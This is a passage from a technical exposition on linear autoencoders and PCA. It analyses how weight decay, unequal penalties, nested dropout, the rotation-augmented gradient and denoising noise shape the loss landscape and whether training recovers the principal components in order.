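Under the product penalty λ‖W2W1‖², by contrast, the slope at zero is −2σ_i², so the penalty shrinks directions of positive variance but never removes them.

Statisticians use the same equivalence to approximate matrices directly. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) covers this in a section headed "Ridge + ridge = lasso", where ridge means a penalty on squares and lasso a penalty on absolute values. Ridge penalties on both factors lower each singular value of the data matrix by λ, or to zero if it is below λ. *Multiple Linked Tensor Factorization* (2025) attributes both the equivalence and the thresholding to 2010 work by Mazumder and colleagues.

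The autoencoder shrinks the data differently because its penalty applies to the map M, not to the reconstruction MX. The standard deviation of the reconstruction along u_i is σ_i − λ/σ_i, so weaker directions shrink more. For the box at λ = 0.2, the standard deviations fall from 2 and 1 to 1.9 and 0.8. The covariance between the input and the output along u_i is σ_i² − λ, which is λ less than the original variance in every kept direction.

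Without the rank limit, the objective with the nuclear norm is convex in M, so it has no poor local minima. The rank limit has no effect on the solution once k is at least the number of variances above λ. For the box at λ = 0.5, an autoencoder with three latent units would keep only u_1 and u_2 at the minimum, although all three units may share them. At λ = 0.2 it would also keep u_3, with a factor of 0.2. A user can therefore make the middle layer wide and control the number of components by increasing λ.

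Both matrices need a penalty for this to work. Chen and colleagues allow different penalties, λ_1 on one layer and λ_2 on the other, and the threshold in their appendix's two-layer result depends only on √(λ_1λ_2), because scaling one matrix up and the other down by the same factor leaves the product unchanged. With a penalty on the decoder alone, one could shrink the decoder indefinitely and enlarge the encoder to compensate. The penalty would approach zero without shrinking the reconstruction, and the loss would have no minimum.

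The tendency towards low rank also appears outside autoencoders. A language model's attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, contain pairs of matrices that act through their product. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that weight decay significantly lowers the rank of these products. They also found that lowering the rank can harm a language model's performance, and saw advantages in setting weight decay for attention layers separately from the other weights.

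### Saddles under weight decay

Weight decay removes some of the saddles, because a critical point can keep only directions with variance above λ. For k = 2, the box has seven families of critical points both without a penalty and at λ = 0.2, four at λ = 0.5, two at λ = 1.5 and one at λ = 5.

The Curvature Theorem of Kunin and colleagues gives the number of descending directions at each critical point, and it uses one formula for the loss with and without weight decay. With weight decay, the term (k − ℓ)(m − ℓ), which counts the ways in which an idle unit can begin to carry an unused principal direction, is too large. Suppose that an idle unit starts to carry u_j with a small weight ε in both the encoder and the decoder. The reconstruction error falls by about 2σ_j²ε² and the penalty rises by 2λε², so the loss changes by about

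2(λ − σ_j²)ε².

The loss falls only if σ_j² > λ. If m_0 is the number of variances above λ, the correct term is (k − ℓ)(m_0 − ℓ). The count of rotations needs no correction, because a rotation that lowers the loss always turns a kept direction towards one of larger variance, which is also above λ.

The error is clearest at the origin, where the published formula gives km descending directions for every λ. But if λ > σ_1², the origin is the global minimum and has no descending directions, as the same paper states for the scalar case. The table lists the corrected counts for the box with k = 2, where the published formula would give 6 at the origin and 2 at the point that keeps only u_1.

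| λ | Variances above λ | Descending directions at the origin | Descending directions when only u_1 is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 (global minimum) |
| 5 | 0 | 0 (global minimum) | not a critical point |

The correction does not affect the theorem's main conclusion. As long as λ differs from every variance, each critical point other than the global minima still has a descending direction, so every saddle is strict. If λ equals some σ_i², the loss near the threshold rises only with the fourth power of the weights, which is why Kunin and colleagues exclude this case.

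Weight decay also makes it easier to prove that training converges. The loss is never smaller than its penalty term, so as long as the loss does not rise, ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖² cannot exceed the starting loss divided by λ. For a run on the box that starts near the origin with λ = 0.5, this limit is about 10.5. The curvature is bounded in the region within this limit, so one can choose a fixed step size small enough for it. Without the penalty, proving that the weights stay bounded required a separate argument about the balance between the layers.

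These results hold for two layers but not for deeper networks. Kawaguchi's theorem says that a linear network of any depth without a penalty has no poor local minima, but Chen and colleagues prove that weight decay can create them when there are three or more layers. With three weights in a row and one-dimensional data of variance 4, the loss near the origin is about

4 − 8w1w2w3 + λ(w1² + w2² + w3²).

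When the weights are small enough, the squared terms are larger than the product of three weights, so the origin is a local minimum for every λ > 0. At λ = 0.2, the loss at the origin is 4, while three equal weights of about 0.98 give a loss of 0.59. In a four-layer example with λ = 0.0001, Chen and colleagues constructed a local minimum with a loss of 59.31, compared with 39.47 at the global minimum. They analyse factorising a fixed target matrix, which is equivalent to training an autoencoder only if the data have the same variance in every direction. They leave general input data to future work.

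### Plaut's claim and the 2019 experiments

Kunin and colleagues began this work because Plaut's theorem about the decoder's singular vectors surprised them. Plaut had mentioned weight decay only in passing, saying it was "found to be beneficial" because it penalises unreasonable factorisations. After they corresponded, he withdrew the theorem. If the loss includes the weight decay penalty and λ is below σ_k², Plaut's claim follows directly from the Landscape Theorem.

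Plaut's other experiment also fits this explanation. He trained an autoencoder with 36 latent units on 11,788 colour photographs of birds, each with 196,608 numbers. The dataset was too large for his computer's memory, so instead of comparing the result with an SVD of all the images, he projected the images onto the left singular vectors of the decoder. The covariance matrix of the projections was approximately diagonal, with entries in descending order. Within the leading subspace, perpendicular directions give uncorrelated projections only if they are the principal directions (assuming distinct variances). The test therefore supports recovery of the directions, but it does not check whether training found the leading subspace.

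In their runs on 20 points in 20 dimensions, Kunin and colleagues used k = λ = 10 and a learning rate of 0.05. They started from random normal weights and used all the data at every step. They trained with Adam, which adapts each weight's step size to its recent gradients. They included the penalty in the loss, whereas AdamW's decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights in a separate step.

On the summed scale the variances are 1, 4, 9, …, 400, and 17 of them exceed λ. The middle layer has only ten units, so the minimum keeps the ten directions with the largest variances, from 121 to 400. The theorem predicts shrinkage factors from 0.917 to 0.975 for these directions. With weight decay, the distance between the encoder and the transposed decoder shrank during training, and the singular vectors of the trained map matched the principal directions up to sign. The paper repeats the training for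 many values of λ, plots the eigenvalues of the map against those of the data, and describes the agreement with the predicted curves as visually perfect.

In a variant with two latent units, they checked that O is orthogonal. They expressed the trained encoder and decoder in principal coordinates, divided out the shrinkage, and applied the remaining matrices to a circle. Under weight decay the circle stayed a circle, as it must if only a rotation or reflection remains, but under the other losses the encoder and decoder deformed it into ellipses.

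The MNIST runs used λ = 10 and lasted 100 epochs, in batches of 32 images. With weight decay and two latent units instead of nine, a scatter plot of the digits' latent codes looked like the PCA plot, except that it was rotated and somewhat compressed along each component.

The comparisons rely mostly on plots and heat maps. Since the theorem already specifies the minima, the experiments mainly show that an ordinary optimiser can get close to one in a moderate number of steps. The synthetic data have well-separated variances, so the experiments do not show how long this takes when the variances are nearly equal.

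### Principal component analysis by training

The Landscape Theorem leads to a method for PCA that Kunin and colleagues call LAE-PCA. On the averaged scale, with step size α, it works as follows:

1. Centre the data, choose k and λ, and start from random weights.
2. Until the weights stop changing, subtract α[W2ᵀ(W2W1 − I)S + λW1] from W1 and α[(W2W1 − I)SW1ᵀ + λW2] from W2.
3. Compute the SVD of the decoder.
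4. Return its left singular vectors as the principal directions, and λ/(1 − s_i²) as the variance along the i-th, where s_i is the i-th singular value.

The formula in the last step comes from solving s_i² = 1 − λ/σ_i² for σ_i². For the box at λ = 0.5, the squared singular values are 0.875 and 0.5, and the formula gives the variances 4 and 1. If a singular value is zero, the formula gives λ, which is only an upper limit on the variance. The corresponding singular vector is then meaningless.

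The SVD in step 3 takes little compute because the decoder has only k columns. For the bird photographs, this means 36 columns instead of 11,788. Training can also process the images in small batches, so the whole dataset doesn't have to fit in memory.

Too large a λ removes components, but too small a λ makes the decoder's singular values almost equal, so that small training errors have large effects. For the box at λ = 0.01, the shrinkage factors are 0.9975 and 0.99. If training left an error of 0.004 in the entry of M that links u_1 and u_2, the SVD would return directions about 23 degrees off. At λ = 0.5, the same error would rotate them by only 0.6 degrees. The estimated variances are similarly sensitive. An error of 0.001 in the first factor changes the estimate of σ_1² from 4 to as little as 2.9 or as much as 6.7 at λ = 0.01, but by less than 1% at λ = 0.5. Measuring the variance of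 the data along the recovered directions, instead of using the formula, avoids this sensitivity in the variance estimates.

Kunin and colleagues suggest two ways to speed up the training. One uses the fact that the loss is convex in each matrix while the other is constant, so one can solve for the two matrices in turn. For a given encoder, the best decoder is

W2 = SW1ᵀ(W1SW1ᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

which requires the inverse of only a k × k matrix. *Ridge Regularization* recommends a similar alternation for approximating very large matrices with mostly zero entries.

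Their other suggestion is to set W1 = W2ᵀ from the beginning, since the two matrices end up as transposes anyway. For k = 1 and λ = 0, this gives Oja's rule, a classical model of how a neuron adjusts the strength of its connections. However, tying the weights without a penalty can create poor local minima when the data have zero variance in some direction. Suppose that two-dimensional data have variance 1 along the first axis and 0 along the second. With a single latent unit and tied weights (a, b), the loss is

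(1 − a²)² + a²b².

The loss is 1 at (0, 2) and about 1 + 2a² for small changes in a, so the point is a local minimum, even though the loss is zero at (1, 0). Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders*, likewise find that with some initialisations, large autoencoders that have tied weights and no penalty are trapped away from the PCA solution. In the example, weight decay removes the trap by shrinking b until the loss falls as a moves away from zero.

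### What remains mixed

Weight decay leaves O undetermined, and O specifies how the latent units share the components. At a minimum that keeps k directions, the covariance matrix of the latent units is

W1SW1ᵀ = O(D − λI)Oᵀ.

The units are uncorrelated only if this matrix is diagonal, which for distinct variances requires each unit to carry a single principal direction. The loss is the same for every O, so training from random weights will almost never produce a diagonal matrix. For the box at λ = 0.5, D − λI has diagonal entries 3.5 and 0.5. A rotation by 45 degrees gives each unit a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1.5 with the other, so their correlation is 0.75.

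Plaut's experiment on MNIST shows the same mixing. When he projected the images onto the decoder's columns, the covariance matrix was not diagonal, but it was diagonal when he used the left singular vectors instead.

In a linear autoencoder, one can undo the mixing after training. The SVD of the decoder also yields O, so replacing W2 by W2O and W1 by OᵀW1 gives an autoencoder with the same loss in which each unit carries one component, in order of variance. Nothing in the loss drives gradient descent to make this last rotation, because the penalty is the same for all latent units. Training alone can recover the components in order only if the loss distinguishes between the units, for example by penalising each with a different strength, as Bao and colleagues do.

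## Objectives that single out each component, and why they converge slowly

Bao and colleagues make the loss distinguish between the latent units by giving each unit its own penalty. Let w_i be the i-th column of the decoder and v_i the i-th row of the encoder. The loss is

(1/n)‖X − W2W1X‖² + Σ λ_i(‖v_i‖² + ‖w_i‖²), with 0 < λ_1 < … < λ_k,

so the first unit is the cheapest to use and the last the most expensive. Their theorem requires distinct variances and λ_k < σ_k². Every local minimum is then global, the encoder at a minimum is the transpose of the decoder, and

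w_i = ±√(1 − λ_i/σ_i²) u_i.

This is ordered recovery, with only the signs left free.

The order follows from the losses already worked out for equal penalties. A unit with penalty λ that carries a direction of variance σ² contributes 2λ − λ²/σ² to the loss. The sum of the terms 2λ_i is the same for every assignment of directions to units, so the best assignment maximises the sum of the terms λ²/σ² by pairing the largest penalty with the smallest variance. For the box with λ = (0.1, 0.2), the ordered assignment contributes 0.5575 and the swapped one 0.58.

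### Why no local minimum has the wrong order

The Transpose Theorem still holds, but the last step of its proof needs more care. Write Λ for the diagonal matrix of penalties, A for W1 − W2ᵀ and R for (I − W2W1)S, as before. Subtracting the encoder equation from the transposed decoder equation now gives AR + ΛA = 0, and multiplying on the right by Aᵀ gives

ARAᵀ + ΛAAᵀ = 0.

The i-th diagonal entry of ARAᵀ cannot be negative, because R has no negative eigenvalues. The i-th diagonal entry of ΛAAᵀ is λ_i times the squared length of the i-th row of A. Both must be zero, so A is zero. The submitted version of Bao and colleagues' paper claimed instead that vᵀΛAAᵀv is non-negative for every vector v, but a reviewer showed that this is false. With penalties 1 and 4, v = (1, 0.5) and an AAᵀ with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the expression equals −0.5. The published proof uses only the diagonal entries.

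The next step is to rotate two latent units, i and j, by a small angle. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged and alters the penalty at the rate 4(λ_j − λ_i)w_i·w_j. At a critical point the rate must be zero, so the columns of the decoder are perpendicular, and M = W2W1 multiplies each w_i by ‖w_i‖². As with equal penalties, M is diagonal in the coordinates of the principal directions. Suppose that w_i had components along both u_a and u_b. M would then multiply both components by ‖w_i‖², and the decoder equation, (I − M)Sw_i = λ_iw_i, would require

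(1 − ‖w_i‖²)σ_a² = λ_i = (1 − ‖w_i‖²)σ_b².

Distinct variances rule this out, so at every critical point each unit either has zero weights or aligns with a single principal direction u_j, with ‖w_i‖² = 1 − λ_i/σ_j².

As with equal penalties, the point is a saddle if a unit is idle or the units miss a leading direction. Because we assume λ_k < σ_k², every idle unit can lower the loss by encoding an unused leading direction.

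The remaining critical points are those where the units carry the right directions in the wrong order. For a unit i that carries direction j, the published formula mistakenly gives the squared length as 1 − λ_j/σ_j², with λ_j in place of λ_i. With the published lengths, the unit with the smaller λ is always the shorter of two wrongly ordered units, and rotating the latent units always lowers the penalty. With the correct lengths, this can fail. For the box with λ = (0.1, 0.5), let unit 1 carry u_2 and unit 2 carry u_1. Their squared lengths are 0.9 and 0.875, so the unit with the smaller λ is the longer one, and rotating the latent units raises the penalty.

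A different rotation, which turns both columns together in the data space, leaves their lengths and so their penalty unchanged. It moves the longer column towards the direction of larger variance, which lowers the reconstruction error. Whenever the lengths differ, one of the two rotations lowers the loss. If they are equal, tilting the less heavily penalised unit slightly further than the other is enough. The wrong order is therefore always a saddle, as Bao and colleagues' theorem requires.

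### The price of a wrong rotation

How hard does the loss push towards the right order? Take k = 2 and start from a global minimum, where the two columns have squared lengths d_i = 1 − λ_i/σ_i². Rotate the latent units by an angle θ. The decoder's columns become

w_1cos θ − w_2sin θ and w_1sin θ + w_2cos θ,

and the encoder's rows change in the same way, so W2W1 stays the same. The new squared lengths are d_1cos²θ + d_2sin²θ and d_1sin²θ + d_2cos²θ. Multiplying them by 2λ_1 and 2λ_2 and subtracting the penalty at θ = 0 leaves

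2(λ_2 − λ_1)(d_1 − d_2)sin²θ.

For the box with λ = (0.1, 0.2), d_1 is 0.975 and d_2 is 0.8, so rotating the latent units by θ away from alignment raises the loss by 0.035 sin²θ. The total variance of the data is 5.25 and the minimum loss is 0.81. At 45 degrees the units mix the two directions equally, which is the worst case, yet the loss is only 0.0175 above its minimum. The reconstruction error is 0.29 at every angle, so monitoring it during training, on either training or validation data, can't show whether the units are aligned.

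Spreading the penalties further apart increases the loss added by rotating the components through an angle θ. With λ = (0.1, 0.5), the added loss is 0.38 sin²θ, about ten times as much, but the autoencoder also shrinks the second component by half. The assumption λ_k < σ_k² prevents the user from spreading the penalties much further.

Bao and colleagues plot the loss of an autoencoder with two latent units as a function of the angle θ and a common scale factor for the weights. The surface has a nearly circular valley with steep walls. Gradient descent first drops to the floor of the valley, where the autoencoder has found the leading subspace, and then moves very slowly along the floor to the correct angle.

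The curvatures for the box show how much the two stages differ. At λ = (0.1, 0.2), the loss has a curvature of 4σ_1²d_1 = 15.6 along the direction that rescales the first component. Along the rotation, the second derivative of the loss with respect to θ is 0.07 and the squared speed of the weights with respect to θ is 2(d_1 + d_2) = 3.55, so the curvature is 0.07/3.55, or about 0.02. The condition number is therefore at least 790. Gradient descent diverges if its step size exceeds 0.13, which is 2 divided by the largest curvature. At a step size of 0.05, an error in the scale of the first component falls tenfold in two steps, while a small error in the angle takes more than 2,300 steps to fall by the same factor.

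### Nested dropout

An older method breaks the symmetry without a penalty on the weights. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, wanted codes that a user could cut off at any length, for compression and for fast search in large collections of images. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Nested dropout draws a number b at random, keeps units 1 to b and switches off all the later ones. Unit 1 must therefore be useful alone, unit 2 must be useful together with unit 1, and so on. On average, training minimises

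Σ p(b) (1/n)‖X − W2I_bW1X‖²,

where p(b) is the probability of drawing b and I_b is the k × k identity matrix with all but its first b diagonal entries set to zero.

If every p(b) is positive, this loss gives ordered recovery. The autoencoder with w_i = u_i and v_i = u_iᵀ reaches the lowest possible error for every b at once, so any other minimum must do so too. Its first b units must then project the data onto the first b principal directions, and its first b − 1 units onto the first b − 1. Subtracting one projection from the other leaves the contribution of unit b alone,

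w_bv_b = u_bu_bᵀ,

which means that w_b = u_b/c and v_b = cu_bᵀ for some number c other than zero. The scale of each unit remains free. Rippel and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the decoder's columns to be perpendicular and of length one, and prove that the solution is then unique (apart from the signs).

Random truncation adds noise, and Bao and colleagues report that the noise keeps the original method from settling exactly on the leading subspace. They therefore train on the average itself. If q_i is the probability that unit i stays on, the average loss is

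tr(S) − 2Σ_i q_i v_iSw_i + Σ_{i,j} q_{max(i,j)} (w_i·w_j)(v_iSv_jᵀ).

The last term contains the probability for the later of the two units because a pair contributes only when both are on, and the earlier unit is on whenever the later one is.

Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders*, proposed summing the errors of all k truncations with equal weight. Apart from a factor of k, this is the averaged loss with every b equally likely. They assume that the covariance matrix is invertible, that its eigenvalues are distinct and that no column of the decoder is zero. Under these conditions, they prove that all local minima are global and that every critical point of the new loss is also a critical point of the plain one. The latent units are uncorrelated at each of these points. The loss and its gradient take hardly more computation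 than the plain error, because the k terms combine into a single expression like the one above. Any optimiser can minimise the loss.

For the box, the two truncations have errors of 1.25 and 0.25 at the minimum, totalling 1.5. Rotating the latent units by θ leaves the error with both units unchanged but raises the error of unit 1 alone to 1.25 + 3sin²θ, so the summed loss is 1.5 + 3sin²θ. Among the rotated minima of the plain loss, only those that permute the components are saddles of the summed loss, although Oftadeh and colleagues describe the rotated minima as saddles without this restriction. At 45 degrees, for example, the point is not critical because the slope with respect to θ is 3.

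The push towards the right angle is much stronger here than under unequal weight decay. For two units of the averaged loss, the price of a rotation is

(q_i − q_j)(σ_i² − σ_j²)sin²θ,

which for the box with equally likely truncations is 1.5 sin²θ, against 0.035 sin²θ for λ = (0.1, 0.2). With only two units, nested dropout aligns them quickly. The trouble comes with many units, because the late ones are seldom on. Rippel and colleagues draw b from a geometric distribution, p(b) = ρ^(b−1)(1 − ρ). In a network with 100 units, trained on small colour photographs with ρ = 0.9, the chance of drawing a number above 50 is about 0.005, and the chance of reaching the hundredth unit is about 0.00003. The late units hardly train. Their solution, unit sweeping, fixes each unit once it has converged and goes on training only the later ones.

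### More units, worse conditioning

Both methods order the units by means of a quantity that has to fit into a limited interval. Under unequal weight decay, the k penalties lie between 0 and σ_k², and the k squared lengths d_i lie between 0 and 1. With many units, neighbours must have similar penalties and similar lengths, and the price of rotating them depends on the product of the two differences. Bao and colleagues compare the curvature for scaling the first component with that for rotating units i and j, where i < j. The condition number is at least

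2(σ_1² − σ_k²)(d_i + d_j) / [(λ_j − λ_i)(d_i − d_j)]

for every pair. They then place the penalties so as to keep the largest of these ratios as small as possible. Even with the best placement, the condition number is at least

2(k − 1)(σ_1² − σ_k²) Σ_{i=2}^{k−1}(σ_i² − σ_k²) / (σ_1²σ_k²).

For nested dropout, the probabilities q_i have to fit between 0 and 1. The ratio for a pair is 8q_1σ_1²/[(σ_i² − σ_j²)(q_i − q_j)], and with the best probabilities the bound becomes

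8σ_1²(k − 1)²/(σ_1² − σ_k²).

Strictly speaking, this second loss has an infinite condition number, because the loss does not change when a unit's encoder weights grow and its decoder weights shrink to match. The bound applies to the directions in which the loss changes.

The table gives both bounds for evenly spaced variances k, k − 1, …, 1. The row for k = 20 has σ_i² = 21 − i.

| Latent units k | Bound for unequal weight decay | Bound for nested dropout |
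|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | 38 | 160 |
| 10 | 583 | 720 |
| 20 | 6,173 | 3,040 |
| 50 | 112,943 | 19,600 |

For these variances, the bound for unequal weight decay grows roughly with the cube of k and the one for nested dropout with the square. The zero at k = 2 arises because the derivation allows λ_k to come arbitrarily close to σ_k². The k-th unit then shrinks to almost nothing and its term in the sum disappears, and with two units there is no other term. Two units are still not easy to align, as the figure of 790 for the box shows.

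In practice the conditioning will be worse than the bounds, because choosing the best penalties or probabilities requires knowing the variances, which the user hopes to learn. In the example with k = 20, under a geometric distribution with ρ = 0.9, as Bao and colleagues define it, the last two probabilities differ by only 0.0135. The ratio for that pair is about 11,800, almost four times the bound. Rotating these two units raises the loss by at most 0.0135, while the 20 variances add up to 210.

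A reviewer of Bao and colleagues' paper asked how a user should choose k different penalties and know that they satisfy λ_k < σ_k². Knowing the variances would not be enough to choose them well. For MNIST with 20 latent units, Bao and colleagues computed the penalties that give the best condition number at the minimum. Training with these penalties was considerably slower in its first phase, because they suit the final rotation rather than weights that are still far from the minimum.

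### Ways around the slow rotation

The simplest remedy is to compute the rotation after training instead of learning it. Kunin and colleagues showed that after training with equal weight decay, an SVD of the decoder gives the principal directions. Training without a penalty requires one more step, because the decoder's columns may form any basis of the leading subspace. One computes an orthonormal basis for their span, projects the data onto it and finds the eigenvectors of the k × k covariance matrix of the projections. For MNIST with 20 latent units, this matrix is only 20 × 20, and the calculation takes negligible time compared with training. Someone who only wants the principal components therefore has little reason to wait for the slow rotation.

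Bao and colleagues were more interested in whether a learning rule of the gradient type can find the components by itself. Such rules are older than the penalties. Oja proposed one in 1982 for a single linear neuron with output y = w·x, which changes its weights after each input by

α(yx − y²w).

The first term increases each weight whose input has the same sign as the output, and the second keeps the length of w close to one. The average change over the data is α(Sw − (wᵀSw)w). This is zero when w is a principal direction, but only the first principal direction is stable.

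Sanger's rule of 1989, also known as the generalised Hebbian algorithm, extends this to k units. With tied weights, so that w_i serves as both encoder row and decoder column, the average change of unit i is

α(Sw_i − Σ_{j≤i}(w_iᵀSw_j)w_j).

Unit 1 follows Oja's rule independently of the other units. Unit 2 learns from what unit 1 leaves unexplained, unit 3 from what the first two leave, and so on. Because the rule treats the units differently, it needs no penalty to put them in order. Near the solution for the box, the error in the length of w_1 shrinks fastest, at the rate 2σ_1² = 8 per unit of training time. A tilt of w_2 towards u_3 shrinks slowest, at the rate σ_2² − σ_3² = 0.75. This tilt is an error in the subspace, not in the rotation within it. The ratio of the two rates is about 11, compared with at least 790 for unequal weight decay.

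The rotation-augmented gradient of Bao and colleagues adds a rotation of the latent units to every ordinary step of gradient descent. At each step it works as follows:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the latent units, K = W1SW1ᵀ.
2. Form a matrix B with the entries ½K_ij above the diagonal, −½K_ij below it and zeros on it.
3. Replace W1 by (I + αB)W1 and W2 by W2(I − αB), and subtract from each matrix α times the gradient of the plain loss at the old weights.

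Transposing B reverses its sign, so I + αB is a rotation up to terms of order α². The two factors cancel in the product W2W1 to the same accuracy, so the extra step rotates the latent units without affecting the reconstruction. Sanger's rule does not preserve the reconstruction in this way. The rotation stops when the latent units are uncorrelated.

For two units that already span the leading subspace, with W1 = W2ᵀ and rows of length one, the angle changes at the rate

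−½(σ_1² − σ_2²)sin θ cos θ.

For the box, a small θ shrinks at the rate 1.5, half the difference between the two variances. Bao and colleagues' theorem gives the full difference as the rate, but its proof omits the factor ½ in their algorithm. The rate depends only on the variances, not on penalties or probabilities that must fit within an interval. In the example with σ_i² = 21 − i, neighbouring units align at the rate 0.5. The largest curvature of the plain loss is 4σ_1² = 80, so the ratio of curvature to rate is 160, compared with bounds of 6,173 and 3,040 for the other two methods. Nearly equal variances still slow the rule down, as they do Sanger's.

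Bao and colleagues also prove that, from any such weights in the leading subspace, the rotation converges to an arrangement in which each unit carries one principal direction, and that the correctly ordered arrangement is stable. The wrong orders are also fixed points, but for the box, the formula shows that the swapped order, at 90 degrees, is unstable.

The relation W1 = W2ᵀ matters because uncorrelated latent units are not enough for ordered recovery. Suppose an autoencoder for the box has latent units (x_1/2 + x_2)/√2 and (x_1/2 − x_2)/√2, and a decoder that recovers x_1 and x_2 exactly. The units each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so B is zero. The gradient of the plain loss is also zero because reconstruction is exact. The rule therefore leaves the weights unchanged, even though both units mix the two principal directions. This cannot happen if the encoder and decoder start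 as transposes of each other, because they then remain so. Small random initial weights come close to meeting that condition.

Training can also find the components one at a time. Maulen-Soto and Boyer (2026), in *Attention-based PCA*, do this with a simplified version of a language model's attention layer. Their layer has a single trainable vector μ and learns to reconstruct each input from the whole set. The layer is nonlinear, but it becomes linear if the inputs are Gaussian and their number tends to infinity. It then multiplies each input by cSμμᵀ, where c is a fixed scale factor. In this limit, training from almost every starting point turns μ towards u_1 or −u_1, and all other critical points are saddles or a maximum. To find u_2, Maulen-Soto and Boyer remove the component along u_1 from the gradient. If μ starts perpendicular to u_1, it stays perpendicular, and the best remaining direction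 is u_2. Repeating this yields the later components in order.

This approach avoids the slow rotation because no two units are drawn to the same direction. But each component can be learned only after the previous ones, and any error carries over to later components. If the estimate of u_1 for the box is off by 5 degrees towards u_2, the best direction perpendicular to it is also 5 degrees off from u_2. Maulen-Soto and Boyer assume that u_1 is known, and they describe their procedure only in the limit of infinitely many inputs. Variational autoencoders, which add noise to the latent units, can also produce units that each carry one component.

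### The experiments

Bao and colleagues compared six methods on MNIST, with 20 latent units: equal weight decay, unequal weight decay, nested dropout with random truncation, its averaged form, the rotation-augmented gradient and a linear variational autoencoder. The unequal penalties ranged from 0.01 to 0.81. They centred each pixel, used all the images at every step, and started from independent random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. They trained with both Adam and Nesterov's method, which adds momentum to gradient descent, and tuned the learning rates for the fastest alignment.

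Two distances measured progress. The distance to the optimal subspace is

1 − (1/k)tr(U_kU_kᵀQQᵀ),

where the columns of Q are the left singular vectors of the decoder. It is 0 when the decoder spans the leading subspace and 1 when its columns are perpendicular to it. The distance to the aligned solution takes, for each principal direction, the decoder column closest to it, squares the cosine of the angle between them, averages over the k directions and subtracts the result from 1. For the three decoders of the box in the table near the beginning, the subspace distance is 0 each time. The alignment distance is 0.35 for the one with columns (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), 0.5 for the one that recovers the directions up to rotation and 0 for the ordered one. Since it accepts the closest column wherever that column stands, the alignment distance does not test the order.

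As the theory predicts, equal weight decay did not align the units. With Nesterov's method, the penalised losses found the subspace long before they aligned the units, and unequal weight decay was especially slow. The rotation-augmented gradient was faster. Adam considerably sped up the penalised losses and the variational autoencoder, and one reviewer of Bao and colleagues' paper wrote that the models trained with Adam seemed to converge best. Adam probably helps because its adaptive step sizes allow usefully large steps even when the gradient along the valley floor is small but steady. It cannot be combined directly with the rotation-augmented gradient. The reviews also included the concern that the rotation-augmented gradient might be useful only without mini-batches, but further runs with batches of 1,000 and 100 images gave similar results with more noise.

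To test how the methods scale with the number of latent units, k, Bao and colleagues generated 5,000 points in 1,000 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 2 to 500 units. They counted the passes through the data until the alignment distance fell to 0.3, stopping after 50,000 passes. With Nesterov's method, unequal weight decay and averaged nested dropout took far longer as k grew. The rotation-augmented gradient scaled much better, even though its tuned learning rate was ten times smaller. Adam again helped the two penalised losses at moderate k, but neither reached the target at large k.

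The target, an alignment distance of 0.3, was loose. A run could meet it with every principal direction 33 degrees away from its closest decoder column, so the runs that failed were still mixing their components heavily after 50,000 passes.

The failures are consistent with the bounds on the condition number, but for unequal weight decay the choice of penalties, which ran from 0.01 to 100, may also have contributed. The paper's main text gives the singular values of the data as 1 to 1,000, but its appendix gives 1 to 100. If these are the singular values of X and the loss averages over the 5,000 points, the range in the main text implies variances of up to 200. At k = 300, σ_k² would then fall below the largest penalty, so the theorem's premise would fail and some units should switch off at the minimum. With the appendix's range, no variance would exceed 2 and the premise would fail for every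 k in the experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the success of the small runs. Averaged nested dropout has no such threshold and also failed at large k, so it gives clearer evidence that slow rotation caused the failures.

Sparse autoencoders have adopted the nested idea, although two reviewers had doubted that these losses matter beyond linear autoencoders because few people train networks with a different penalty for every unit. The experiments also show that, whatever the penalty, a wrong rotation adds so little to the loss compared with the reconstruction error that the loss curve can look flat for most of a run while the latent units are still rotating.

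## Noise, dropout and variational training as penalties

Training methods that corrupt the input, switch latent units off at random, or add noise to the latent code act as implicit penalties. In a linear autoencoder, one can average the loss over this randomness exactly, which gives the plain reconstruction error plus a penalty on the weights. The symmetry of this penalty determines how much of PCA one can read from the trained network.

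### Denoising

A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input x + ε and learns to output the clean x. Suppose that the entries of ε are independent, with mean zero and variance s². With M = W2W1, the error is (I − M)x − Mε. When we average its squared length over the noise, the cross term vanishes and ‖Mε‖² becomes s²‖M‖². The expected loss is therefore

(1/n)‖X − W2W1X‖² + s²‖W2W1‖²,

which is the product penalty with λ = s². The calculation uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so Gaussian and Laplace noise of equal variance have the same effect.

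Completing the square shows that, up to a constant, this loss equals

‖M(S + s²I)^{1/2} − S(S + s²I)^{−1/2}‖².

The second matrix has singular values σ_i²/√(σ_i² + s²), which are in the same order as the variances. By the theorem of Eckart and Young, the best M of rank k keeps the k leading directions and multiplies each by

p_i = σ_i²/(σ_i² + s²).

This is the slope from regressing the clean coordinate on the noisy one. For the box at s² = 0.5, the factors are 0.89 and 0.67, compared with 0.875 and 0.5 for weight decay at λ = 0.5. Noise shrinks directions without a threshold, so with a third latent unit the autoencoder would also keep u_3, with a factor of 0.33, whereas weight decay would remove it.

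The penalty depends only on the product W2W1, so the loss keeps its full symmetry, and the columns of the decoder may be any basis of the leading subspace, just as without a penalty. Without noise, the product is a projection whose non-zero eigenvalues all equal one, but with noise its eigenvalues are the p_i. These differ if the variances differ, and the eigenvectors of the product are then the principal directions in the right order.

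One can find the eigenvectors of W2W1 without forming this m × m product. If v is an eigenvector of the k × k matrix W1W2, then W2v is an eigenvector of W2W1 with the same eigenvalue. For the box's decoder with columns (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the best encoder at s² = 0.5 has rows (0.89, −0.67, 0) and (−0.89, 1.33, 0), and W1W2 has the eigenvectors (1, −1) and (1, −2). Multiplying these by W2 gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), which are u_1 and −u_2. The left singular vectors of the same decoder are each 32 degrees away from these directions.

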